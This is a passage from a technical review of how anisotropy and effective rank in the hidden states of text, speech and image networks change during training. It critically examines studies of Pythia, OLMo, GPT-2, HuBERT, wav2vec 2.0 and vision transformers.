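The two findings are compatible. An untied model can have nearly orthogonal token embeddings and strongly shifted unembedding vectors. A tied model uses one matrix for both purposes, which ends up shifted less than a separate unembedding matrix but more than separate token embeddings. Whether a model's "embeddings" are anisotropic can therefore depend on which matrix a researcher measures. This fits Machina and Mercer's report that the larger Pythia models, which are untied, have isotropic embeddings.

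Tying the matrices does not always produce a large shift. Three of the larger Gemma models tie theirs and still have thresholds between 0.07 and 0.09. Guha leaves the cause open.

GPT-OSS-120B is a different kind of exception, with separate matrices and a threshold of 0.23. Shravan found a mean cosine of only 0.05 for its token embeddings. The standard deviation of the cosines must then be about 0.09, nearly five times that of isotropic vectors with 2,880 coordinates. If we scale the vectors to equal length, these figures give an uncentred participation ratio of about 95. The model's token embeddings are therefore anisotropic mainly because they are spread unevenly across directions, which neither the rare-token account nor Adam's shift of the mean explains.

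## How the hidden states of text models change during training

A text model computes its hidden states anew for every text, so training changes them only by changing the weights of the layers that produce them. Researchers track these changes by running the same texts through successive checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Each Pythia model, for example, comes with 154 checkpoints, from step 0, before any training, to step 143,000.

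Separate studies suggest that training adds a good deal of common shift. The untrained 12-layer GPT-2-style network described earlier had a mean cosine of 0.46 in its last layer, compared with 0.885 in the trained GPT-2. But the untrained network was measured on random tokens and GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, so the inputs could account for part of the difference.

### Random and trained weights in one network

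An informal experiment compared the trained GPT-2 Large with a copy whose weights were random but had the same norms, using the same prompts for both. In the random copy, most pairs of tokens in a prompt had a cosine similarity above 0.9 by layer 5 of 36, and the effective rank fell quickly. In the trained model, far more tokens stayed apart, and the effective rank was roughly 250.

In ALBERT, which applies a single block repeatedly, the trained weights prevented rank collapse only up to the depth used in training. The base version was trained with 12 repetitions. When it was run with 24, the effective rank of its hidden states began to fall after about the twelfth, and by about the twentieth all tokens in a prompt had nearly the same vector.

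The random copy differs from GPT-2 at step 0 because trained weights are usually larger than initial ones, and larger weights make random attention layers collapse faster. The effective rank of 250 is also weak evidence about the model. Most of the prompts had between 300 and 512 tokens, and the effective rank of a set of vectors cannot exceed the number of vectors. This probably explains why models with 768 to 1,600 dimensions all had effective ranks near 250.

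More importantly, the experiment compared tokens within one prompt, so it is good evidence that training counteracts rank collapse, but it can't show whether there is a shift common to all texts.

### Three phases of pretraining

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measures the spread of hidden states across many texts at successive training checkpoints. It covers Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and two OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion. For about 10,000 web texts, the paper takes the last layer's hidden state for the last token and calculates the effective rank from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Because each text contributes only one vector, the similarity between tokens from the same text does not affect the result.

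The loss fell almost steadily, but the effective rank did not. It went through three phases:

1. **Collapse.** The effective rank drops rapidly while the learning rate is still rising to its maximum. Models at this stage produce repetitive text that hardly depends on the context.
2. **Expansion.** The effective rank grows two- to threefold.
3. **Contraction.** Variance gathers in the leading directions again, and the effective rank falls.

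The same sequence appeared in intermediate layers. In OLMo-2 7B, further expansion and contraction followed late in training, so the number of phases isn't fixed.

The collapse occurs while the learning rate is rising, which in Pythia-2.8B lasts for only the first 3 billion of 300 billion training tokens, or 1%. A study that starts at a later checkpoint would cover only the expansion and contraction. The formula for the effective rank assumes centred vectors. If the vectors still shared a common shift, growth in that shift could account for part of the initial drop.

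*LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) compares two 28-layer models trained on time series, one starting from random weights and the other from a trained language model. The hidden states of the randomly initialised model collapsed in every layer and then expanded. The pretrained model seemingly had no such collapse, and its effective rank on time series fell only moderately. Its effective rank on text fell from about 165 to 25 as it lost its ability to predict language. The initial collapse therefore seems to occur when a model learns from random weights, not in every new round of training.

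*Logic Before Language* (2026) studied models trained first on other material, such as formal logical derivations, and then on text. Their hidden states also expanded and then contracted, though the timing and amount varied from layer to layer. In the contraction phase, the model that had started with logic reached a much lower effective rank than the others, so the earlier training material affected the final spread of the hidden states even after a long period of training on text.

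### Abilities that appear in each phase

Li, Agrawal and colleagues compared the phases with what the Pythia models could do. They measured, among other things, how closely a model's predictions agreed with those of a reference predictor based on simple statistics of the model's training text. This predictor finds the longest preceding string of tokens that also occurs in the training text, and predicts from what followed it there. In 89% of cases the matching string had at most five tokens, so agreement mostly reflects knowledge of short phrases.

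This agreement rose during the expansion and peaked near its end. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, improved mostly during the contraction, while accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, rose throughout both phases. Li, Agrawal and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational. Models learn short phrases before harder things for many reasons, so the timing alone cannot show that contraction helps them answer questions.

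They also removed principal components from the trained models' hidden states and tested the models on SciQ again. OLMo-2 7B answered 97.0% of the questions correctly with all components and 96.6% without the top ten. With only the top ten, it answered 15.5% correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and with only the top 50 it answered 30.8% correctly. This agrees with the language-identification results for Qwen3-8B. Contraction concentrates variance in a few directions, but the information the model needs to answer remains mostly outside them.

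### Intrinsic dimension and the leading direction

Razzhigaev and colleagues had already found an expansion and then a contraction when they measured intrinsic dimension in four Bloom models, Pythia-2.8B and TinyLlama on text from Wikipedia. The average across layers rose sharply at first and declined later in training, and three estimators gave similar curves. The turning points did not correlate with the length of the learning-rate warm-up.

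Over the same period, the share of variance along the top principal component grew and then levelled off in both Bloom-3B and Pythia-2.8B. A space can expand while one direction becomes more dominant, because the two measures respond to different parts of the spectrum. Suppose the top direction holds 20% of the variance and 20 others share the rest equally. The effective rank is then 18. If the top share doubles to 40% while the rest spreads equally over 200 directions, the effective rank rises to 47. The hidden states have then become more anisotropic as measured by the top component's share of variance, but less anisotropic as measured by effective rank.

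In the decoders GPT-2, GPT-J, OPT, Llama 2 and Falcon, which generate text, the top-component share peaked in the middle layers. It varied much less with depth in the encoders BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

A few unusually long vectors could produce the peak in decoders. If two vectors in a batch of 4,096 point the same way and are 100 times as long as the others, they account for 83% of the total squared length. The vectors for the first token of each text are likely candidates, because in GPT-2 they are nearly identical to one another in layers 2 to 11 of 12, where the peak also appears. Repeating the measurement without first tokens would test this.

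*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that effective rank in trained decoders rises through the early layers, peaks and then stays roughly level. The other decoder measurements therefore do not show a general loss of dimensions in the middle layers. Later layers make much larger changes to the hidden state than earlier layers do, up to ten times as large, but in most models these changes use fewer directions.

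### Why the expansion reverses

To find out what drives the phases, Li, Agrawal and colleagues built a model simple enough to analyse. It multiplies an input by one matrix to get a short feature vector, which takes the place of the hidden state, then multiplies that vector by a second matrix to get a score for each class. The model has no attention, activation function or normalisation. They trained both matrices with the same cross-entropy loss as a language model, but used plain gradient descent instead of Adam.

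This model's hidden states also expanded and then contracted. The model first separated the frequent classes and its predictions for them became more confident, which increased the effective rank. When it began to separate the rare classes, no unused directions were left, so it placed those classes along existing directions, mostly the dominant one.

The contraction occurred only when class frequencies were unequal and the features had fewer dimensions than there were classes. Language models meet both conditions, since token frequencies are very unequal and vocabularies usually contain many times more tokens than the hidden state has dimensions. With a squared-error loss in place of cross-entropy, the features expanded and then levelled off.

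In their theory, the contraction happens because each direction grows in proportion to its current size. But proportional growth alone cannot lower the effective rank. If two directions of size 4 and 2 both double, they become 8 and 4, and their shares of the variance stay the same. The effective rank falls only if the larger direction also grows by a larger factor, which happened in the simulation but is not explained by the proportional rule alone.

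Still, the experiment shows that uneven spread can increase during training without attention or the optimiser's treatment of rare tokens, which checkpoints of full models cannot show. The same process may not dominate in a transformer, where those other mechanisms also act.

### Changes after pretraining

Most language models go through further training before release. Li, Agrawal and colleagues followed one 8-billion-parameter Llama model through three such stages. Fine-tuning on example answers and training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers both raised the effective rank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded automatically checkable results, such as correct solutions to mathematical problems, lowered it.

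In the last stage the model also tried a narrower range of solutions. After 2,400 steps it solved more competition problems than its predecessor when both had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when both had 256. Li, Agrawal and colleagues suggest that a higher effective rank helps a model search through different solutions. One sequence of models is not enough to show this, because the reward pushes the model toward a narrower set of answers regardless of what happens to its hidden states.

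### Mean queries and mean keys

The evidence so far mostly concerns uneven spread. Godey and colleagues looked for a common shift developing inside self-attention during training. They tracked the average query and the average key in each attention head across checkpoints of MultiBERT, a set of retrained BERT models, using 128 samples from WikiText-103.

During training these two averages moved along the same line, in either the same or opposite directions. The cosine between them tended to rise in the first layers and became negative in the last layers. Two random directions in a 64-dimensional head would typically have a cosine of about 0.125 in absolute value. The movement began in the first few steps in one head where the averages moved in the same direction, and after 8% of training in one where they moved in opposite directions. Over the whole of training, the dot products between queries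 and keys grew and attention became sharper in every layer.

Godey and colleagues connect these observations by arguing that aligned means produce larger dot products, which make it easier for attention to focus on particular tokens. Part of this argument fails because the dot product of the two means adds the same amount to every score, and softmax cancels it, as in the untrained block with shifted inputs. Aligning the means therefore makes the scores larger without making attention sharper.

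A long average query vector can sharpen attention because it gives high scores to the keys that extend furthest in its direction, whatever the individual query. The keys must vary for this to happen, but their average doesn't have to shift. The growth of the average query could therefore contribute to sharp attention, but the matching growth of the average key needs another explanation. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is a correlation.

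### The last layer of the Pythia models

Machina and Mercer found that the larger Pythia models have isotropic embedding spaces, which makes these models the main counterexample to the claim that anisotropy is inherent to transformers. They also conclude that these models optimise their final layer normalisation for isotropy. According to Kulkarni and colleagues, this line of work analyses the last layer's hidden states, and Machina and Mercer measured isotropy with the partition-function score and the mean cosine.

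In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), who have also called anisotropy inherent, measured the mean cosine similarity between hidden states in every layer of the GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and Gemma models. Most layers were anisotropic to some extent at every model size. The last layer, however, was either nearly isotropic or highly anisotropic. Among the Pythia models, it was highly anisotropic only in those with 160 million parameters or fewer.

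The two teams therefore agree on most of the facts but disagree about what follows from them. A large Pythia model has a common shift in most of its layers and almost none in its last. Machina and Mercer's result refutes the claim that a trained transformer must end with shifted hidden states, but not the claim that self-attention tends to produce a shift in the layers before that, because those layers of Pythia have one.

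Layer normalisation can remove the shift in a single step. Let $\hat x$ be the standardised hidden state, g the learned scale and b the learned offset. If training sets

$$b=-g\odot\operatorname{mean}(\hat x)$$

where ⊙ multiplies matching coordinates and the mean runs over many tokens, the outputs have a mean of zero. The scale can also shrink an outlier dimension. RMSNorm normally has no offset, so models that use it cannot centre their hidden states this way.

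But the offset doesn't guarantee isotropy, since GPT-2 has one too and its last layer is still strongly shifted. Weight tying may contribute, since GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its token embeddings and its unembedding, while Pythia uses separate ones. Untied weights don't guarantee isotropy either, because the small Pythia models have them and are still anisotropic.

Nor can the centring be perfect in a model without output biases. Suppose that, averaged over contexts, the logit of "the" should exceed that of some rare word by 10. The average difference between the two logits is

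$$(w_{\text{the}}-w_{\text{rare}})\cdot\bar h=10$$

where $\bar h$ is the mean hidden state. The mean must therefore have a length of at least 10 divided by the distance between the two unembedding vectors. If that distance is 1 and hidden states are 100 units long, a mean of length 10 is enough, which corresponds to a mean cosine of only 0.01. A model can thus be nearly isotropic by this measure and still use a shared component to favour frequent words.

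Neither of Machina and Mercer's measures can show that the variance is evenly spread. Li, Agrawal and colleagues found that the last layer of Pythia models contracts late in training. The same hidden states can therefore have almost no common shift and still become less evenly spread as training continues.

### A sudden shift in the small models

Godey and colleagues found that in the small Pythia models, the shift in the last layer increases abruptly late in training, around the point where the models' performance starts to decline. For Pythia-160M, accuracy on SciQ fell from 79.6% at its best checkpoint to 73.4% at the end of training. The singular values of the unembedding matrix had been growing more equal, but at about the same time as the shift, one of them suddenly became much larger than the rest.

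This timing is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the rare-token account, in which training moves the vectors a little further at every step. The timing fits Machina and Mercer's conclusion that anisotropic models do not develop as earlier theories predicted.

Godey and colleagues propose that small models have too few dimensions for next-token prediction. If the hidden state has d dimensions, the unembedding matrix has a rank of at most d, which limits the combinations of logits a model can produce across contexts. To measure the effect of this limit, they froze several trained models and gave each a new unembedding matrix of restricted rank. Predictions became noticeably worse once the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of model size. This threshold lies between the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M, the largest model with a strongly shifted last layer, and the 1,024 of Pythia-410M,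 the smallest without one.

Two models complicate this account. The loss of Pythia-410M also rises late in training, although its last layer stays nearly isotropic. The OLMo model that Kulkarni and colleagues trained to match Pythia-14M did not deteriorate, even though its hidden state has equally few dimensions. A narrow hidden state may make a late collapse possible, but it does not cause one by itself.

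Kulkarni and colleagues also found that the last layer's hidden states change much less with training settings than the unembedding matrix does. The effective rank of the hidden states barely changed with batch size and showed little correlation with the effective rank of the matrix. Measuring one therefore cannot substitute for measuring the other, even though the model uses both to make every prediction.

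### Frequent tokens and the direction of gradients

Bernas and colleagues propose a way that word frequency could make hidden states spread unevenly, starting with token embeddings. They recorded each token's embedding at a series of checkpoints after the warm-up and measured its average distance from its mean position. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, frequent tokens stayed closer to their mean positions than rare ones did, with a correlation of about −0.5 between distance and the logarithm of frequency.

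The next step is to assume that related vectors lie on a curved surface. Close to any point, such a surface is almost flat. For example, a point that moves 0.1 along a tangent from a circle of radius 1 ends up only about 0.005 from the circle. If frequent tokens stay close to their centres, most of the variation during training is along the tangent directions, and very little is perpendicular to the surface.

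The gradient for a weight matrix is the error signal multiplied by the layer's input, so it is also larger along the directions in which the inputs vary most. In the circle example, the tangent part would be about 20 times as large. Bernas and colleagues argue that each update makes the network respond more strongly to those directions, which then receive still larger gradients.

They tested this on ten models. For each layer, they used the leading principal components of the hidden states from early checkpoints as a stand-in for the tangent directions. They then compared the gradient's strength in these directions with its strength in an equal number of perpendicular ones. They also removed the leading directions and measured how much this raised IsoScore*, calculated here from the gradients rather than the hidden states. Each table cell gives the value for the first 30% of training, then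 for the last 30%.

| Model and layer input | Gradient strength relative to perpendicular directions | Rise in IsoScore* after removal |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, middle layer | 58.7, 21.8 | 16.1%, 2.3% |
| OLMo-1B, last layer | 66.1, 27.1 | 11.3%, 1.6% |
| EuroBERT-610M, middle layer | 21.3, 2.3 | 24.1%, 1.8% |
| EuroBERT-610M, last layer | 20.6, 1.6 | 22.7%, 1.1% |
| ModernCamemBERT, middle layer | 66.2, 337 | 37.1%, 190% |

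In these rows, removing the same number of perpendicular directions changed IsoScore* by less than 0.4%. The concentration usually weakened later in training, but it grew in the French encoder ModernCamemBERT. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, removing the early directions raised IsoScore* by 32% early in training and lowered it by 2.5% late in training. Bernas and colleagues conclude that anisotropy forms mainly early in training and that later training largely preserves it.

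The effect was weaker in EuroBERT, a family of multilingual encoders. The correlation between frequency and distance was about −0.2 in the smaller model and 0.1 in the larger. Bernas and colleagues treat this as a milder form of the same pattern. They suggest that frequent words have less influence in EuroBERT because its mix of languages is balanced and its training task is to fill in half of the tokens. But their argument starts from a negative correlation, and the larger model's is positive, so this step has little support in that model.

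The gradient test is also weaker evidence than it seems. The gradient contains the layer's input as a factor, so it would be strongest along the inputs' leading principal components even if the error signal were unrelated to them. A high ratio is therefore largely a result of the hidden states already being unevenly spread. The reported significance levels cannot correct for this, because they come from comparing the leading directions with 20 random sets of perpendicular ones, which by construction have less variance. Also, 20 comparisons cannot give a p-value below 0.048.

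A feedback loop remains plausible. Uneven hidden states produce uneven gradients, which could then make the hidden states more uneven. Testing whether the gradients have this effect would require an intervention, such as weakening the gradient along the leading directions early in training and measuring whether the hidden states then spread more evenly.

### How outlier dimensions develop

Before training, the random feed-forward layers shift the hidden states in a random direction, so all coordinates contribute to the shift to a similar degree. In a random direction with 768 coordinates, the three largest account for only about 4% of the squared length. In the last layer of the trained GPT-2, three coordinates account for 97% of the mean cosine. Most of GPT-2's final shift must therefore have formed during training, even if some of the initial direction survives.

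One way to measure this growth is kurtosis, which for coordinates centred on zero is the average fourth power divided by the square of the average second power. It is 3 for values that follow a bell curve and much higher when a few values are extreme. The earlier example, with 767 ordinary coordinates and one at 50, has a kurtosis of about 450.

The Adam optimizer probably helps to align the large values with single coordinates. In a transformer with RMSNorm and no learned scales, rotating all hidden states and adjusting the weight matrices to match would leave every prediction unchanged. Training the rotated model with plain gradient descent would follow the same path, rotated, but training it with Adam would not, because Adam rescales each coordinate separately. For a gradient of (1, 0), Adam's first step has a length equal to the learning rate. For the same gradient rotated by 45 degrees,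 (0.71, 0.71), the first step is 1.41 times as long. Adam's steps therefore depend on how the gradient is oriented relative to the coordinate axes, but this doesn't explain why one coordinate becomes so large.

Attention sinks are a second likely cause. Softmax weights must add up to one, so a head must put its attention somewhere even when its output isn't useful, and many heads put it on the first token. Large values in a few coordinates can distinguish that token from the others.

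One experiment removed both conditions by allowing attention heads to attend to nothing and running Adam in a randomly rotated coordinate system. After instruction tuning, an ordinary model had a kurtosis of 565 for the first token and 69 for the average token, while both values were just under 3 in the modified model. Optimisers that rescale whole matrices, such as Shampoo and Muon, treat rotated versions of a problem alike, so they should also produce fewer outlier dimensions.

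However, a kurtosis of 3 is not evidence of isotropy. Rotating the cloud with one coordinate at ±50 spreads its large values over all 768 coordinates and lowers the kurtosis to about 3, but leaves the participation ratio at 1.7 and every cosine unchanged. Removing outlier dimensions makes a model easier to store with fewer bits per number, but determining whether its hidden states have become more evenly distributed requires the covariance spectrum and the mean.

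## Speech models and other kinds of network, before and after training

Several explanations of anisotropy in text models depend on word frequency. Researchers can test these explanations on speech models, because sound does not arrive as items from a vocabulary. They can also look for anisotropy in networks without attention, where self-attention cannot be the cause.

### How audio becomes a sequence of vectors

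*k2SSL* (2024) describes how HuBERT, a widely used speech model, processes audio and is trained. The input is a recording with 16,000 measurements per second. Convolutional layers slide small learned filters along the signal and condense it into 50 vectors per second, called frames. A transformer then turns the frames into hidden states. HuBERT has no table of token embeddings. During training, it replaces spans of frames with a mask vector and predicts which cluster each masked frame belongs to. The clusters come from k-means, which sorts standard acoustic features into 100 groups in the first round of training.

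wav2vec 2.0 has almost the same architecture but a different task. As Sadok and Alameda-Pineda (2026), in *InsideSSL*, explain, it has to pick out the correct speech unit for each masked frame from a set that also contains wrong ones. data2vec has no discrete units at all and predicts averaged hidden states from a second "teacher" network. None of these models needs transcripts.

Whisper does need them, because it is a speech recogniser with an encoder for sound and a decoder that writes text. According to *Stride-k Subsampling* (Cho, Choi and Kim, 2026), Whisper's encoder always receives 1,500 vectors. They are 20 milliseconds apart, but each depends on about 65 milliseconds of sound.

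HuBERT's clusters vary in frequency, but none is likely to be as rare as a rare word. Its usual training set, 960 hours of audiobooks, contains about 173 million frames, or an average of 1.7 million per cluster, so a cluster 100 times rarer than average would still occur 17,000 times. Whisper is a weaker test, since word frequencies could affect its encoder through the decoder. Anisotropy in data2vec would be the hardest to explain by frequency.

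Neighbouring Whisper vectors share 45 of their 65 milliseconds of audio, so a study that compared mostly nearby frames would find high cosines in almost any model. Choosing pairs at random largely avoids this problem. In a ten-second recording with 500 frames, only 1.2% of pairs are within three steps of each other, and in a collection of 1,000 such recordings, only 0.1% of pairs come from the same recording. Overlap is a bigger concern for covariance measures, which need many independent vectors.

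### A common shift in trained speech models

Godey and colleagues ran wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper on Common Voice, a collection of sentences read aloud by volunteers, and measured the cosine similarity between pairs of frames drawn at random from the whole validation set. The mean was at least 0.2 in every layer of every model. Silence alone is unlikely to explain this. If a fifth of the frames were silent and had identical vectors, pairs of silent frames would make up 4% of all pairs and add about 0.04 to the mean.

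A mean cosine of 0.2 corresponds to a mean unit vector 0.45 long, so every layer has a common shift once its vectors are scaled to equal length. Godey and colleagues nevertheless found that in HuBERT and the base version of Whisper, layers with a longer mean vector did not reliably have a higher mean cosine. They concluded that anisotropy does not always go together with drift. However, their test uses the absolute length of the mean, which is also a weakness of the test on character-level text models. It also has only one data point per layer, so it could easily miss a real relationship.

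In *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*, Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025) examined wav2vec 2.0 models trained on English, French, Mandarin or Vietnamese. They averaged the frames of each speech sound and compared the typical length of these averages with the length of their overall mean. The two lengths were very similar in every layer, so the averages form a cloud that is far from the origin relative to its width. But averaging exaggerates this effect, because it removes the variation among frames of the same sound. For example, if frames of length 1 have a mean cosine of 0.46, and differences between speech sounds account for a quarter of the variance, the overall mean is 68% as long as a typical frame but 88% as long as the typical average for a speech sound.

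The value of 0.46 comes from *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech*, in which Rosina Fernandez, Guillaume and Wisniewski (2025) used 1,000 random pairs of frames from Spanish recordings to study XLSR-53, a 24-layer wav2vec 2.0 model trained on 53 languages. Their formula is one minus the cosine, but they interpret high values as strong anisotropy, which only makes sense for the cosine itself. If the formula is correct as written, the mean cosine is 0.54. Either value is far above the typical 0.03 for a random pair in 1,024 dimensions.

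Frames from the same recording were not noticeably more similar to each other than frames from different recordings. This is evidence against rank collapse as the main cause, because rank collapse makes frames more similar only within each recording.

In most layers, one coordinate had a much higher average than the rest:

| Layer of XLSR-53 | Highest coordinate mean | Second highest | Median of all coordinate means |
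|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (transformer input) | 18 | 17 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 65 | 14 | 0.9 |
| 12 | 90 | 15 | 0.9 |
| 18 | 116 | 13 | 0.9 |
| 22 | 27,151 | 7,948 | −459 |
| 24 | 2 | 1 | 0.0 |

In layers 1 to 23, the gap between the top two is a factor of about 3 to 10, not the several orders of magnitude that Rosina Fernandez and colleagues describe. The shift in layer 22 is also spread over many coordinates. Half of them have means of −459 or lower, and together these add at least a seventh as much to the squared length of the mean vector as the largest coordinate does.

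They then tested whether cosine similarity was still useful for finding spoken words in recordings. Each of 300 queries was a recording of one of 30 Spanish words, and the task was to rank 1,000 recorded sentences so that those containing the word came first. Dynamic time warping, an algorithm that allows for differences in speaking speed, matched the query's frames to the most similar stretch of each sentence. With the best layer, 54.7% of the top ten sentences contained the word, compared with 16.8% for standard acoustic features. Both figures include the sentence that the query came from, which always ranked first. Without it, they are about 50% and 8%.

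Search still works because a common shift raises nearly all the cosines by a similar amount, and the ranking depends on the differences between them. Even the last layers, where the cosines hardly varied, gave useful results. The experiment did not test search with the shift removed, so anisotropy may still have made the results worse.

Nakamura, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Speech Unit Extraction via Independent Component Analysis*, grouped the frame vectors of XLS-R, another multilingual wav2vec 2.0 model, into 2,000 clusters and trained a speech recogniser on the cluster numbers. Without preprocessing, the cosines between cluster centres were around 0.6. Subtracting the mean and rotating the axes made the centres nearly perpendicular, but the character error rate on a difficult test set barely changed, from 9.2% to 9.3%. Standardising each coordinate lowered it to 7.5%, and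 whitening, which gives every principal component the same variance, lowered it to 7.2%. So in XLS-R, the vectors' uneven variance across directions interfered with clustering, but their shared offset from the origin did not. This may not hold for other models, because a further transformation that builds on whitening lowered the error rate to 7.1% in XLS-R but raised it in WavLM and a multilingual HuBERT.

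### Phones and speakers in trained and untrained models

Mohamed and colleagues measured uneven spread in six self-supervised speech models and two untrained baselines. The trained models were wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, data2vec, two versions of WavLM, and CPC-big. WavLM resembles HuBERT but also learns from noisy and overlapping speech, and CPC-big has recurrent layers in place of a transformer. The baselines were HuBERT and CPC-big with random weights. Every network processed the same English recordings of 40 speakers, with at least eight minutes from each.

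Each frame had a speaker label and a phone label, a phone being a speech sound such as the vowel in "see". Mohamed and colleagues averaged all frames with the same label to get one centroid for each of the 39 phones and 40 speakers. They used cumulative residual variance, their area-under-the-curve measure, to determine how evenly the centroids were spread and whether the directions that separate phones were perpendicular to those that separate speakers. They also trained linear classifiers to identify the phone or the speaker from a single frame.

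The phone centroids were much more evenly spread in the trained models than in the untrained ones, and the difference was smaller for speaker centroids. Across all models and layers, the isotropy of the phone centroids had a rank correlation of 0.94 with phone accuracy. Within individual trained models, the correlation was between 0.69 and 0.90. For speakers, isotropy and accuracy were significantly correlated only in wav2vec 2.0 and data2vec.

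All trained models represented phones and speakers in nearly perpendicular directions. Untrained HuBERT came fairly close to this in its last layers, but untrained CPC-big did not. This separation also correlated with phone accuracy, but less strongly (0.54 across all models).

The results for individual frames were quite different. Mohamed and colleagues calculated IsoScore from 250,000 frames and found values from almost 0 to 0.18, which in 768 dimensions correspond to participation ratios from about 1 to 139. Untrained HuBERT had scores comparable to those of the trained models. In HuBERT and WavLM, higher isotropy went with better phone accuracy but worse speaker accuracy.

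Averaging frames into centroids explains how training could make the phones more isotropic but not the frames. It averages out the variation among frames with the same label, which can be most of the total variation. For example, if the phone centroids have a variance of 1 in each of 38 directions, and frames of the same phone vary along one further direction with a variance of 1,000, the participation ratio is 38 for the centroids but only about 1.1 for the frames. Using centroids also gives rare and common phones equal weight, and 39 centroids can span at most 38 directions, however many the frames span.

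The high correlation with phone accuracy is also not very surprising, because evenly spread centroids give a linear classifier more directions along which to separate phones. If the centroids differed only along one direction, such as loudness, the classifier would have to tell 39 phones apart along a single line. The correlation is therefore good evidence about how a model arranges phones, but it is not good evidence that the model benefits from isotropic hidden states.

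The frame scores of untrained HuBERT show that uneven spread can exist in a speech model before training, but not that the random layers create it, because the sound is already uneven. Sadok and Alameda-Pineda found that mel spectrograms, which record the energy in each frequency band over time, concentrate their variance in a few directions much more than the early layers of trained models do. An untrained speech model may pass on the unevenness of this strongly correlated input, whereas an untrained text model starts from nearly isotropic token embeddings. Feeding random noise to an untrained HuBERT would help show whether the unevenness comes from the layers or the input.

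The low scores in data2vec suggest that uneven spread doesn't require a vocabulary or even discrete training targets. However, the checkpoint's label, "base-960h", is also the name of a released version fine-tuned on transcripts, and that version would have learned to predict characters.

### What speech training changes

The layers of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT are almost identical, so comparing the two models gives some evidence about the effect of the training task. Sadok and Alameda-Pineda calculated the entropy of the eigenvalue shares within each recording and divided it by the highest possible value. In most models this score fell gradually from about 0.82 in the early layers to 0.75 in the last. For a recording with 500 frames, the effective rank would drop from about 163 to 106. In the base version of wav2vec 2.0, however, the score in layer 11 of 12 fell almost to the level of the mel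 spectrogram.

The formula doesn't subtract the mean, so either a growing common shift or a more uneven spread could cause the drop. Without that subtraction, a mean cosine of 0.46 with 500 frames of equal length would keep the score at or below 0.65. The shift within recordings must therefore be smaller in the other layers than the average for XLSR-53, unless the software removed it before the calculation.

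Gubian and colleagues also found that the accuracy of their phone classifiers dropped sharply in layer 11 of the English and French models. They suspect that the architecture is responsible. But HuBERT has nearly the same architecture and doesn't show the drop in entropy, so the contrastive training task is a more likely cause.

Checkpoints allow a more direct test, although they cover only part of training. In *Towards Automatic Assessment of Self-Supervised Speech Models using Rank*, Aldeneh, Thilak and colleagues (2024) trained nine HuBERT models for 300,000 steps. They summed the frames of each recording and calculated the uncentred effective rank over 10,000 recordings. The rank rose throughout training, fastest at the beginning. In layer 9 it averaged 290 after about 10,000 steps and reached 441 in one configuration and 608 in another by the end.

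Text models went through a collapse, an expansion and a contraction, but only the expansion is visible here. A collapse in the first few thousand steps would have been over before the earliest measurement. The missing contraction fits the simplified model that Li, Agrawal and colleagues used to explain the phases in text. In that model, features contracted only if there were more classes than dimensions, and these HuBERT models have 768 dimensions and at most 500 clusters. But adding up frames removes much of the variation between speech sounds, so a contraction among individual frames could have gone unnoticed.

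*Towards Early Prediction of Self-Supervised Speech Model Performance* (Whetten, Maison and colleagues, 2025) measured individual frames in 30 models that combine attention with convolution, trained with different batch sizes and amounts of masked audio. The effective rank after 50,000 steps correlated at −0.90 with the word error rate after 200,000 steps and fine-tuning, while the training loss correlated at only about −0.3. Models that used more directions early in training tended to make fewer errors later. However, batch size and masking could have affected both the effective rank and the error rate, and the relationship disappeared for Basque speech, where all the models performed about equally well.

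Godey and colleagues could not follow queries and keys during speech training because they found no released checkpoints. Since then, *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) has examined intermediate checkpoints of six Dutch wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT models. *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) did the same for two matched models. Classifiers could detect phone boundaries from the earliest checkpoints, but information about which phone was spoken developed during training. This agrees with the large difference in phone centroids between trained and untrained models. Measuring the mean and the covariance spectrum at such checkpoints would show when the common shift forms and whether the spread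 changes with it.

### Speech networks without attention

Mohamed and colleagues cite one earlier study of isotropy in speech, *Analyzing the Representational Geometry of Acoustic Word Embeddings* by Abdullah and Klakow (2023). It examines convolutional and recurrent networks, none with attention, that turn a recording of a single word into a 512-dimensional vector. Abdullah and Klakow trained these networks with four objectives and compared them with untrained versions.

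IsoScore ranged from 0.002 to 0.095, which corresponds to about 2 to 50 directions in use. The untrained networks scored close to 0, and every training objective raised the score. Abdullah and Klakow conclude that anisotropy is an inherent property of the encoder and does not emerge from training. Some of the uneven spread could instead come from the input sound, as with untrained HuBERT.

The untrained convolutional network also had a strong common shift, with cosines close to 1 for every pair of words. Replacing ReLU with tanh lowered the cosines, though they remained closer to 1 than to 0. The difference is better explained by ReLU's asymmetry, since tanh is symmetric, than by its lack of an upper limit, as Abdullah and Klakow suggest. The shift that remained with tanh probably has two other causes. All initial parameters were random numbers between −0.05 and 0.05, and if these included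 the biases, they added the same vector to every input. The network then averaged over time, which amplifies an existing shift.

After training with a contrastive objective, which pulls recordings of the same word together and pushes recordings of different words apart, the cosines between different words centred on 0. A network without attention can therefore start with an extreme common shift and lose it through training. This shows that attention isn't necessary for a shift, though it could still cause one in a transformer.

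### Image networks

Godey and colleagues ran the same measurement on image networks, using photographs from ImageNet. Among four vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat them like tokens, several had a clearly positive mean cosine in some layers. ViT had low values in all its layers, and MiT seemed to be isotropic. So by this measure, a trained transformer can lack a common shift, and not only in its last layer as in the larger Pythia models.

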